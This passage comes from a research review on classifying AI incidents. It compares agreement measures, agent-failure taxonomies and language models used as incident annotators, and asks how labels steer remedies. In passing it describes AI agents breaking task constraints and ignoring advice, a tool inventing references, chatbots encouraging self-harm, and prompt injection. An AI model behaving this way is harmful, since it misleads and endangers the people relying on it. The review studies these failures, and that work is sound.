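| Overreliance, unpreparedness | Overreliance, inconsistency | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Unpreparedness | Overreliance | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third and fourth pairs have the same Jaccard index, but MASI scores the fourth as a worse disagreement. In the third, analyst B might have stopped looking sooner, whereas in the fourth each analyst saw something the other did not. This distinction is sensible for many purposes, but a firm deciding whether to pay for training might care only whether both analysts found unpreparedness.

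Neither the Jaccard index nor MASI similarity corrects for chance on its own. Suppose two analysts label every incident overreliance without reading the reports, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to add unpreparedness. Their label sets will match half the time and score 0.50 on the Jaccard index the other half. This gives respectable-looking averages of 0.75 for Jaccard and 0.67 for MASI.

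Researchers can remove this effect by using the MASI distance in Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed distance to the distance expected by chance. For the coin-tossers, both distances are 0.33, so alpha is 0.

Passonneau also suggests testing whether the labels relate to other features of the data as expected. For AI incidents, one could check whether organisations labelled as unprepared took longer to notice their failures.

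### A test on failures of AI agents

Luan and colleagues provide a rare comparison of these approaches because their annotators gave each of the 536 failures every label that applied and also chose one as primary. Three annotators with software engineering backgrounds worked independently. The four categories were breaking a task constraint, repeating steps or stalling, leaving a problem unresolved, and acting in a way that didn't match the plan or the result. The annotators also identified the earliest step where the error was both clear enough to act on and connected to the eventual failure.

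| Decision | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step where the failure began | 0.81 | 91% |
| Unresolved problem: present or not | 0.72 | 79% |
| Broken constraint: present or not | 0.70 | 91% |
| Mismatch of plan, action and result: present or not | 0.69 | 83% |
| Primary category | 0.62 | 86% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.57 | 52% |
| Repetition or stalling: present or not | 0.37 | 69% |

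The annotators agreed more on the kind of step where things went wrong than on the kind of failure. All three picked the same step in 74% of cases. Analysts of human-AI incidents could try agreeing on the step first, such as when Deloitte's staff asked the tool to complete the references, and then debating the category. But Luan's annotators had a complete log of every run, while analysts of public incidents often must guess the order of events.

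The kappa of 0.62 for the primary category calls for some caution. Pairs of annotators agreed on the primary category 90% of the time. With that much agreement, kappa could be as low as 0.62 only if a single category made up at least 84% of their answers. In the final labels, no category is primary in more than 38% of cases. These figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for a fourth annotator who reviewed the labels and sometimes changed them.

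Annotators agreed least on repetition because they had to decide when trying again becomes unreasonable. The written guidance now excludes a first failed action and one justified retry, and puts an unresolved problem without repetition in the other category. Luan and colleagues present the low agreement as a reason for this rule, so it isn't clear whether the annotators had the rule from the start.

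Counting all labels, the average failure fell into 2.77 of the four categories, and 87% of failures fell into the category for a mismatch between plan, action and result. When annotators may apply every relevant label, the categories can barely distinguish one case from another. The primary label helps because it indicates where to intervene, though the guidance does not treat it as the single root cause.

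The fourth annotator's changes are also a reason to be cautious about relying on agreement between annotators. The fourth annotator added 123 labels that none of the other three had proposed and removed 69 that at least one of them had proposed, including 16 cases where all three had found a broken constraint.

### Whether categories can be exclusive without becoming too coarse

Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether an incident taxonomy can cover every case without its categories overlapping or becoming too coarse to be informative. Formally, this is easy. Three categories that can each be present or absent give eight combinations, counting the one where all are absent, and every incident fits exactly one. But the number of combinations doubles with each new category, so the 12 failure modes in the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy would give 4,096, far more than its 695 incidents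 could fill. More combinations also make it harder for annotators to agree. Luan's three annotators had only four categories, and they all chose the same combination in barely half of the cases.

The opposite approach is to merge categories until they stop overlapping. The MIT field with "AI", "human" and "other" is about as simple as a scheme can be and covers every incident, but it leaves out almost everything that someone studying human-AI interaction failures would want to know.

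Codebook writers can keep the detail and still require a single answer by adding a rule for which category takes priority. Jiao and colleagues tell their coders to choose the failure most directly involved in the harm to a child. Luan's annotators look for the earliest step where someone could have acted on the error. For the Deloitte report, coders using a rule like Jiao's would focus on the reviewers who passed the false references, and so perhaps choose overreliance, while coders using a rule like Luan's would focus on the decision to let the tool complete the references, or on the lack of a procedure that would have prevented it. Two teams with opposite rules could each be highly consistent and still report different leading causes for the same incidents.

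Some failures also fit none of the three working categories. Suppose a hospital has trained its doctors to use a diagnostic system that has performed well for years, and requires a second opinion, but both the system and the second doctor miss a rare disease. The trust was warranted, the safeguards existed, and nothing suggests that the system had behaved differently in similar cases. An analyst whose codebook requires one of the three categories would have to mislabel this case.

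A more practical design would ask a separate question about each of the three categories instead of making analysts choose between them. Each question would have the answers "yes", "no" and "not enough evidence", which are exclusive and exhaustive even though the categories are not. For the Deloitte report, an analyst might answer "yes" for overreliance and "not enough evidence" for inconsistency, since nobody has published repeated runs of the tool. The answer for unpreparedness would depend on whether the codebook counts a procedure that nobody followed. Analysts would still disagree, but readers could see whether they disagreed about what happened or about how strong the documentary evidence was. Anyone who needed category counts that sum to the number of cases could also ask for a primary label, and print the rule for choosing it beside the counts.

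## Whether language models classify incidents more consistently than people

A language model has labelled far more of the AI Incident Database than human annotators have. A model can apply the same written instructions to every incident without getting tired, so it might avoid some of the inconsistency that Ergai found in human analysts. Checking whether its labels are right is harder, because most tests compare models with a few people who often disagree with each other.

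### How the MIT tracker works

Mylius described the AI Incident Tracker in April 2025, when it used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The software sends the model two requests for each incident:

1. The model reads the raw reports, writes a summary and lists the harms. It then chooses a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels.
2. The model rates the severity of each harm. This time it sees only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications.

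The tracker also places each incident in one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. It stores a short justification for every decision and rates whether the reports contained enough information to classify the incident reliably.

A drawback of splitting the work is that the model can't rate a harm in the second request if it overlooked that harm in the first. In early spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. The stored justifications help the developers trace such mistakes, but a sensible justification doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

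The company Arcola AI now runs the software. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of the 13 kinds of harm.

### The case for using a model

A team slightly larger than CSET's could keep up with new incidents, though their volume is the usual argument for automation. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, or about 49 a month, while CSET's annotators averaged 12 or 13 a month. If two people each spent an hour on every new incident, they would need about 100 hours a month between them.

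At the same rate, applying a new taxonomy to the 1,600 incidents already in the tracker would take one person 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, and someone would have to repeat that work whenever the definitions changed. Mylius gives reclassification as one of the two main reasons for using a model. Using a model also partly addresses Sidhu and colleagues' worry that updating a taxonomy prevents comparison with earlier years, because researchers can apply the new categories to those years as well.

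### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the fullest test of the tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, one from each of the seven MIT domains and a second from each of the three most common. They used the raw reports and the same instructions as the model, and ignored anything else they knew. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each question. Researchers ran eight models on the same incidents and compared the models' answers with the agreed labels.

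The researchers counted exact matches for causes, domains and subdomains. Severity and risk level have a natural order, so for these they also used a weighted kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings. A rating three levels off counts nine times as much as a rating one level off.

| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Main measure | Models with the original instructions, relative to the reviewers' agreement with each other |
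|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa (reviewers: 0.31) | Several models higher |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa (reviewers: 0.56) | Leading models well below; four of the eight under zero |
| Causes | 30 | Exact matches | All eight higher |
| Domain | 10 | Exact matches | Most about the same |
| Subdomain | 10 | Exact matches | Some lower, by about one incident |

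The reviewers' kappa of 0.31 for severity is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, so models did not have to do very well to beat it. The kappa may be low partly because reviewers had to rate each incident for ten kinds of harm, most of them probably rare.

On the EU risk level, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. With ten ratings per model, chance could explain one such score more easily than four, though all four models may have misapplied the same definition. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the errors were too high and 57% were too low.

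The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where their classifications differed from the consensus, and propose clearer instructions. It proposed five clarifications, which the researchers tested one at a time and then together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every taxonomy.

That result is too favourable, because the researchers wrote and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. A clarification could correct the classification of one of those incidents and be useless for any other. The researchers also chose the best of as many as 56 combinations (eight models, each with the original instructions, one of five clarifications, or all five together), so the best result was probably partly luck. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study with human-reviewed incidents held back for checking.

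Ten incidents are too few to settle much. A model that matched the consensus on seven of them could have a long-run agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The tracker's home page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, warns that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study, while its page on harms describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts. Both statements are defensible after a pilot of this size, but someone who read only the second could easily think that the model's reliability had been established.

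### What it means to match people

Matching the human baseline is also easier than it sounds, because the pilot compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus the reviewers reached after discussion.

If two reviewers each independently choose the right domain for 80% of incidents, and never choose the same wrong domain for an incident, they will agree on 64% of incidents (0.80 × 0.80). If discussion always leads them to the right answer, each reviewer's original labels will match the consensus 80% of the time. A model that matches the consensus 64% of the time will equal the human baseline of 64% agreement while making nearly twice as many mistakes as either reviewer (36% versus 20%).

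Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, avoided this problem by treating the model as one more rater. They used an older and smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to search the AI Incident Database for two kinds of incident: injuries or damage involving self-driving vehicles, and chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Three people rated a sample for the first topic and four for the second. Each rater judged whether an incident involved the right subject and the right event, and it counted as a full match only if it involved both. The figures are average kappas:

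| Topic | Decision | Between people | Between the model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| | Right event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| | Right event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people more than they agreed with one another on full matches, but less on three of the four separate questions. This is possible because raters could answer "indeterminate" to those questions, and the model had instructions to prefer that to "false" when in doubt. If a person answers "false" and the model answers "indeterminate", they disagree about the question but both leave the incident out of the count.

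Mengesha and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check because they ran one model once and compared only a few pairs. One person agreed perfectly with the model on full matches for chatbots, possibly because the model's labels had leaked during rating. Without that pair, the model's average agreement would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the figure for people.

Models have done less well on some other tasks. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks were exposed to AI in reported incidents. Its kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, below the reference level they had set. Ibrahim and colleagues found a kappa of 0.53 for overreliance between three models' unanimous label and one person's label.

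An earlier study, *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025), used expert grades instead of measuring agreement. GPT-4 and members of the research team classified incidents from the database by harm, location, affected population and other features. Two experts then scored the results out of ten without knowing which were the model's. The model averaged 7.73 and the people 7.17, though the model's scores varied more. But the experts scored the model on 11 incidents and the people on nine, so the model may have scored higher only because it had easier cases.

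The study also shows that a human benchmark can be wrong. Chen and colleagues marked GPT-4 down for placing Stanford University in "Stanford" instead of Palo Alto, but the university's postal address is Stanford, California. The experts also found typing errors and wrong places in the human labels, and noted a lack of consensus about the classes of harm.

### Two models with the same notes

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, ran a much larger study that used no human labels for its main test. They looked through 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures that users gave no sign of noticing, and concluded that these made up 79% of all failures. They sorted these failures into eight "archetypes". The "confidence trap", in which the AI system confidently gives wrong information and the user accepts it, is the closest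 to overreliance.

Potts and Sudhof developed the categories by reading conversations themselves, then supervised two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as annotators. When the models classified whole transcripts, they didn't agree well enough, so Potts and Sudhof split the task into two stages. First, the models tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration by the user. Then each model chose the archetypes based on a short report of the signals, without the transcript.

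On 10,000 conversations, this raised kappa from 0.62 to 0.84 for whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. For the archetypes overall, it rose from 0.52 to 0.81. The change was very uneven:

| Archetype | What happens | Kappa from transcripts | Kappa from signal reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The user accepts a confident wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint | 0.16 | 0.81 |
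| Death spiral | The AI system repeats itself despite corrections | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is plausible but misses what the user wanted | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI system contradicts itself without acknowledging it | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Partial recovery | The conversation only partly recovers from an error | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's goal | 0.28 | 0.32 |

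The eighth archetype, "mystery failure", is for anything unexplained. It has a kappa of 0.84, but that row of the table is probably mislabelled. The annotators disagreed about it in 7% of the sample, or about 700 conversations, yet the final data contain only ten mystery failures in 100,000 conversations. The row may instead show agreement on whether any archetype applied.

Both annotators read the same signal report, which pooled the tags from Opus, GPT-5.4 and a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose Opus tags a factual error in a conversation and GPT-5.4 doesn't. If they worked from the transcript, they might disagree about whether the incident was a confidence trap. In the two-stage method, they both receive a report that the models disagreed about a factual error, and they can both classify the incident the same way from that report. The second kappa therefore doesn't measure their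 original disagreement about the error.

The figures for the signals suggest that this happened often. Kappa was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence, the two signals most relevant to the confidence trap. The 0.92 therefore shows that two models can assign the same label when given the same notes. The 0.51 from transcripts is a better guide to how often they would agree after reading a conversation independently.

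Pooling three models' notes may still have made the labels more accurate, just as discussion can improve the work of human analysts. Potts and Sudhof don't report how well the labels agree with human labels, so we can't tell. They argue that people often need AI help to review these conversations thoroughly, because some involve difficult code or switch between languages. They could test the method's reliability without people by having two separate groups of models do the job, each with its own signal report, and comparing the archetypes the groups choose.

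Accuracy matters more when models judge models of their own generation. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including the annotators, answer 2,000 of the original requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Much of the drop is probably real progress, but an annotator that has learned the same false claim as the model it is checking won't mark the claim as an error.

### Using an annotator on new data

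Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. It reports that OpenAI's o1 model marked each failure as present or absent in 1,242 records of agents at work. The model's agreement with human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77. Three people who helped develop the taxonomy had reached 0.88 with one another.

Other researchers now use MAST with different models. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept the original instructions, definitions and examples but replaced the annotator with GPT-5 mini. It reports that, with a new training method, coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0% of conversations. The 0.77 agreement with experts was measured for o1, so GPT-5 mini's agreement with experts could be different. Because GPT-5 mini judged both sets of conversations, some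 of its errors should cancel out, unless the training also changed how the agents wrote in a way that made their failures harder to spot.

The data can change as well as the model. Sowietzki and colleagues found that agents ignoring another agent's input accounted for 17.3% of failures in their experiments, compared with 1.9% in MAST's own data. Human reviewers confirmed that these agents had received useful advice and not acted on it. Because this failure was so rare in MAST's data, the annotator could have classified it badly with little effect on the overall kappa. Anyone applying MAST to a new kind of system therefore needs to check the annotator's reliability again.

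### When a consistent model is wrong

The MIT pilot also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. In Ergai's test, people chose the same category 78% of the time when asked again after two weeks. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the wide range among the models shows that software isn't automatically more consistent than a person.

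The most consistent model was not always the most accurate. Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the reviewers' agreement on harm severity. Opus fell short on the EU risk level until the researchers changed its instructions.

Researchers can also make a model more repeatable without making it better at the task. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often attributed the same failure to different steps across repeated runs, much as human experts disagreed with one another. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, would reduce this variation. Suppose a model at a high temperature labels the Deloitte report overreliance six times out of ten and unpreparedness the other four. At the lowest temperature, it might answer overreliance every time, which would make its self-consistency perfect but hide how close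 the two labels were.

A model's repeatable mistakes are easier to correct than a person's occasional ones. If a model always treats missing supervision as overreliance, its developers can change the instruction and reclassify the whole database. But a systematic error also biases the total in one direction, whereas a person's occasional errors may partly cancel out.

A stable error distorts trends less as long as the incidents stay similar, but the mix of incidents has changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that between 2021 and 2025 the tracker attributed a growing share of incidents to humans rather than AI, and that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents. If the model tends to attribute deepfakes to the user, the share attributed to humans will rise as deepfakes become more common. This rise would reflect a real change in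 the kinds of incident people report, but its size would depend on how the model divides responsibility between the user and the system. TIME has already reported on the tracker's results, while noting that the approach "has yet to be fully validated".

### Using several models

Another approach is to have several models classify each incident and trust the labels they agree on. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models from different companies independently sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope. It treats agreement as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a sign that an incident is ambiguous. It also reports that its counts are weaker for the 342 incidents described in news summaries than for the 6,297 described in technical security records. Most analysts of human-AI failures work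 with material much closer to the news summaries.

*MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same responses, correct answers and definitions, and the models still disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. Human reviewers could start with the cases where models disagree.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret because they may share mistakes. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of incidents. If their errors are independent, all three will mislabel only one incident in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will mislabel one incident in ten and never disagree. Models learn from much of the same text and, in these projects, read the same reports, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

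Reviewers who check only the incidents on which the models disagree will miss the errors the models share. They also need to check a random sample of the incidents on which the models agree, and to classify each one before seeing the models' label, because otherwise they may just accept it.

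## Whether the chosen category changes what gets fixed

An incident's label matters once someone uses it to decide what to fix. Until then, a wrong label can stay in a database for years without hurting anyone. Usually, analysts label the incidents, an organisation ranks the categories by number of incidents, and the largest category gets most of the safety budget.

Each of the three working categories would lead an organisation to spend money on a different fix. If Deloitte's managers had classified their failure as overreliance, they might have changed the tool so that it flagged every reference nobody had opened. If they had called it inconsistency, they would have examined the model, perhaps testing it on repeated runs or switching to another one. If they had called it unpreparedness, they would have paid for training and written a checking procedure. A large firm could do all three,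 but most organisations have to choose which to do first.

### How nine wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company has 100 incidents, and a perfect investigation would attribute 45 to overreliance, 35 to unpreparedness and 20 to inconsistency. The company's analysts make mistakes only between the first two categories. The table compares two patterns of mistakes:

| | True number | Nine overreliance cases labelled unpreparedness | The same nine, plus nine the other way |
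|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 45 | 36 | 45 |
| Unpreparedness | 35 | 44 | 35 |
| Inconsistency | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct labels | 100 | 91 | 82 |
| Kappa against the truth | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

When nine overreliance cases are mislabeled as unpreparedness, unpreparedness becomes the larger category, by 44 to 36, and the company pays for training before it looks at the interface. Yet 91 of the 100 labels are right. Expected agreement is 0.45 × 0.36 + 0.35 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.356, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.356) / (1 − 0.356), or 0.86, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Six such mistakes would also put unpreparedness ahead, by 41 to 39, with a kappa of 0.91.

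With 18 errors split evenly between the two directions, kappa is lower but the ranking is correct. The direction of the errors therefore matters more than their number if a company acts on its totals. The number matters more if it fixes incidents one at a time, because 18 incidents get the wrong remedy instead of nine.

Errors in one direction are easy to produce, for example with a codebook rule to choose unpreparedness whenever a report doesn't mention training. A reliability test wouldn't reveal the problem if every analyst followed that rule. The kappa values in the table compare the labels with the truth, which the company doesn't know.

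A reversed ranking does not always change the decision. If the company divided its budget in proportion to the counts, overreliance would get 36% instead of 45%, a much smaller error than putting all the money in the wrong place. The decision may also stay the same if one remedy works better than the other. Suppose a better interface would prevent a fifth of overreliance incidents, while training would prevent half of those caused by unpreparedness. On the true counts, the interface would prevent nine incidents and training about 17. On the wrong counts, the company would expect seven and 22. It would choose training either way, but the wrong counts would lead it to overestimate how many incidents training would prevent.

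### Aviation programmes and the errors they target

Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, also built a tool for comparing an organisation's remedies with its errors. *Developing a Methodology for Assessing Safety Programs Targeting Human Error in Aviation* (2006) presents this tool, a 20-cell grid called the Human Factors Intervention Matrix (HFIX). The grid sets four types of unsafe act (decision errors, skill-based errors, perceptual errors and violations) against five types of remedy: changes to the organisation, the crew, the technology, the task or the physical environment. A safety manager can place each existing programme in the grid and look for gaps.

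Earlier research gave reason to expect gaps. Studies for the FAA had found that the share of accidents involving each type of aircrew error had stayed fairly stable since 1990, despite years of safety programmes. A review of NASA's aviation safety technologies had rated nearly half as having no effect on aircrew error. Only one of the technologies was aimed mainly at skill-based errors, the most common type.

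To test the matrix, Shappell and Wiegmann collected 614 recommendations from joint government and industry working groups. Eighteen graduate students with aviation experience took about four hours of training and then worked in teams of three. For each recommendation, they chose one type of remedy and every type of error they thought it would affect, then discussed their answers and agreed on a final one.

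The teams thought that 72.6% of the recommendations would affect decision errors, which played a part in only about a third of accidents. They linked about half to skill-based errors, which played a part in 45% to 80% of accidents, depending on the type of flying. Only 7.3% of the recommendations would change the task itself, and 1.3% would change the physical environment.

This comparison is useful, but it may overstate the gap. Pilot decision-making was one of the working groups' six subjects, so many recommendations about decisions were to be expected. The students also linked each recommendation to almost two types of error on average, so the 72.6% doesn't measure a share of effort or money. Shappell and Wiegmann accept that the percentages need not match, since some errors may take more effort to prevent than others.

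The labels are another weak point. The study doesn't report how often the students agreed before they discussed their answers. Its main finding also depends on the distinction between decision errors and skill-based errors, which analysts often confused in Ergai's later test. Decision errors had the lowest agreement of all 19 categories in that test.

The study also doesn't describe any programme that changed because of the matrix. A year later, in *Developing a Methodology for Assessing Safety Programs*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2007) still wanted more research before anyone used HFIX to generate programmes as well as evaluate them.

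In their 2006 report, Shappell and Wiegmann describe a "mitigation bias" in which engineers tend to recommend engineering solutions and psychologists tend to recommend changes in behaviour. If they are right, labels may have less influence than the matrix implies. Two companies could agree that a failure was overreliance and still respond differently, one with a new screen and the other with a training course.

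### Investigators who start from the remedy

*What you find is not always what you fix*, an interview study of 22 accident investigators from various Swedish industries, found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy was already available. This was one of many departures from the usually assumed ideal, in which investigators find the cause first and then choose a remedy.

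Investigators may also have little time left for remedies. The 108 Swedish investigators surveyed for *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* spent comparatively little time on the recommendation phase and generally had poor support for it.

If investigators stop once they reach something they can fix, the remedy helps determine the category. Deloitte can't retrain OpenAI's models, but it can require a second reader to open every source. An investigator at Deloitte might therefore stop at the lack of this check, and an analyst reading the report would classify the failure as unpreparedness. An investigator at OpenAI might instead stop at the model's tendency to invent references. In both cases, the label would match the remedy without having influenced it.

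Twenty-two interviews can show that this happens but not how often. Because it does happen, a match between categories and remedies is weak evidence that the categories guided the choice of remedy.

### One category, several possible remedies

Hoffmann argues that AI incidents need different remedies depending on how the harm happened. Three of the six mechanisms in CSET's scheme are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are failures of the AI system, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. Better security may reduce misuse and attacks, but it does nothing about integration harm. Performance testing may reduce AI failures, but it won't make people better at supervising a system.

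Hoffmann acknowledges that the mechanisms often occur together. For example, a testing company used voice recognition software to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

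Hoffmann treats this as a failure of human oversight. An analyst could just as reasonably call it an AI failure, since software that flags almost everyone as suspicious is not working properly. The first label suggests better review and the second suggests better testing, but either might have prevented the deportations. Analysts who disagree about the category can still both recommend useful fixes.

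In other cases, the obvious remedy for a category would not work. NarxCare gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors may overrule the score, but many are afraid of losing their licences if they appear to prescribe too much, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Someone who looked only at the doctors' behaviour might call this overreliance and suggest a warning on the screen, but the warning wouldn't make it safer for a doctor to ignore the score.

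Driver-assistance systems show the same problem with training as a remedy. US regulators found many crashes in which the system had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Even a better-trained driver couldn't have reacted in time, so the fix had to be in the car's design.

Even the right category may not lead to an effective remedy. Designers often add explanations of an AI system's output to reduce overreliance, but according to Hoffmann, these explanations have made people's biases worse in some studies. People who knew more about AI relied on it less, but sometimes distrusted good advice and made less accurate decisions.

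Hoffmann also assumed that harm was unintentional when it was unclear whether a developer had meant to cause it. This is fair to developers who may have done nothing wrong, but it moves doubtful cases from "harm by design" to "integration harm". A regulator might ban a system in the first category but allow one in the second under different conditions.

### Fixes for failures of AI agents

The closest evidence on labels and fixes for AI comes from software developers' public records. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified 1,196 failures of AI agents that developers discussed on GitHub, a site for sharing and maintaining code. They used 65 types of failure and also recorded whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible.

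When an agent's call to an online service fails, the right fix depends on the cause. If the agent invented an invalid argument, a developer should probably change the agent or make it check its requests, but if the request was valid and the service was down, changing the agent's reasoning wouldn't help. If a scheme labelled both cases "tool failure", a developer couldn't tell from the label which fix was needed.

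Li and colleagues looked at 50 failures of this general kind and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 were labelled external, and developers fixed all ten by changing something outside the agent. The other seven were labelled as the agent's fault. Developers fixed four of these by changing the agent and three by changing the configuration, framework or documentation. The label therefore matched the place of the fix in 14 of the 17 cases.

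These labels cannot have influenced the fixes, because the researchers assigned them afterwards. The fixes may have influenced the labels, since the annotators used discussions, code changes and descriptions of fixes as evidence, and had to revisit vague labels when a fix revealed the mechanism. An annotator who saw that a developer had repaired the connection to an outside service would naturally attribute the failure to the service. Li and colleagues describe the result as exploratory and say that nobody has yet tested whether using their labels leads to better repairs than using symptoms alone.

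A team would also struggle to prioritise a failure that its taxonomy leaves out. Li and colleagues compared their scheme with MAST, the taxonomy of failures in teams of AI agents, and found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, which barely covers problems such as external services going down. A team that used only MAST would have to omit these failures or force them into categories that don't fit.

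The 63% is a rough estimate, because deciding whether a failure fits a taxonomy is itself classification. Li and colleagues checked 50 failures individually and judged that 39 did not fit MAST. Their comparison of types had excluded 33 of the same 50. The two methods agreed on only 36, a kappa of about 0.32. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, so it may still be the better choice for studying coordination.

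### What organisations do after AI incidents

Many responses to AI incidents don't depend on a diagnosis of the cause. For *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles from the OECD's AI incident monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract what people had done in response, and found responses in 6,893 articles. They then sorted the responses with an MIT taxonomy that other researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks.

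Much of what they found had no place in that taxonomy, so they added four categories:

- Corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature or suspending a system.
- Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions.
- Financial and market measures, such as compensation.
- Avoidance and denial, where an organisation rejects responsibility or denies that there was any harm.

Popchanovska and colleagues also added two subcategories to the existing categories, one for investigations and one for training and support. Of the 23,994 labels that GPT-5-mini assigned, 9,629 (40%) were for new subcategories. They describe this as a 67% increase in the taxonomy's coverage, but 67% is the number of labels for new subcategories divided by the number for old ones. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32.

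Some responses to a failure do not depend on how it is classified. Deloitte corrected its report and refunded part of the fee, and it could have done both whether the cause was overreliance, inconsistency or unpreparedness. Similarly, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after having to pay a refund. An organisation that turns a system off may not need to know exactly why it failed until it wants to turn it back on.

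The labels describe only the responses, although Popchanovska and colleagues present their work as a link between diagnosis and remedy. To find out whether companies respond differently to overreliance and to unpreparedness, researchers would have to label the causes too and compare them with the responses. They would also have to count incidents instead of articles, since a widely reported incident can produce dozens of articles about the same response. News stories may also favour responses that are easy to report, such as lawsuits, over new checking procedures inside a company, which usually aren't made public.

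The study gives no agreement figure for its labels. The researchers reviewed 300 classified texts by hand and revised the model's instructions until they were satisfied. Changing the instructions altered each category's share by only 1% to 3%, which suggests the overall distribution is stable but doesn't show that it is correct.

### How categories affect priorities

Organisations use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks, to decide which risks need a safeguard, a test or an audit. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares a ranking by about 29 practitioners with one based on incidents. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. This kappa compares how the risks were ranked, so it doesn't measure whether two people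 would label an incident the same way.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Practitioners ranked it first among 20 risks, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. They ranked misinformation thirteenth, and it was second in the data.

These differences don't necessarily mean the practitioners were wrong. Organisations already defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks may succeed and become public. Misinformation probably ranks high in the data partly because the categories overlap. A political deepfake could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that gets past safeguards through images or video, and whichever category the classifier assigns most often will grow at the expense of the others. The statistical model behind the incident ranking corrects for known classification errors, but it can't correct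 for cases that human reviewers also found ambiguous.

OWASP limited the effect of labelling errors by giving the practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. In the final list, published in August 2026, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation came seventh out of ten. The data could still move a risk substantially up or down if the two rankings were far apart, but a labelling error would have to be large to matter. The practitioners have their own biases, including a tendency to stick to last year's list.

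Priorities can also depend on what a database counts as an incident. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public records about AI agents and separated harm that had happened from weaknesses that someone had only demonstrated:

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
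| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
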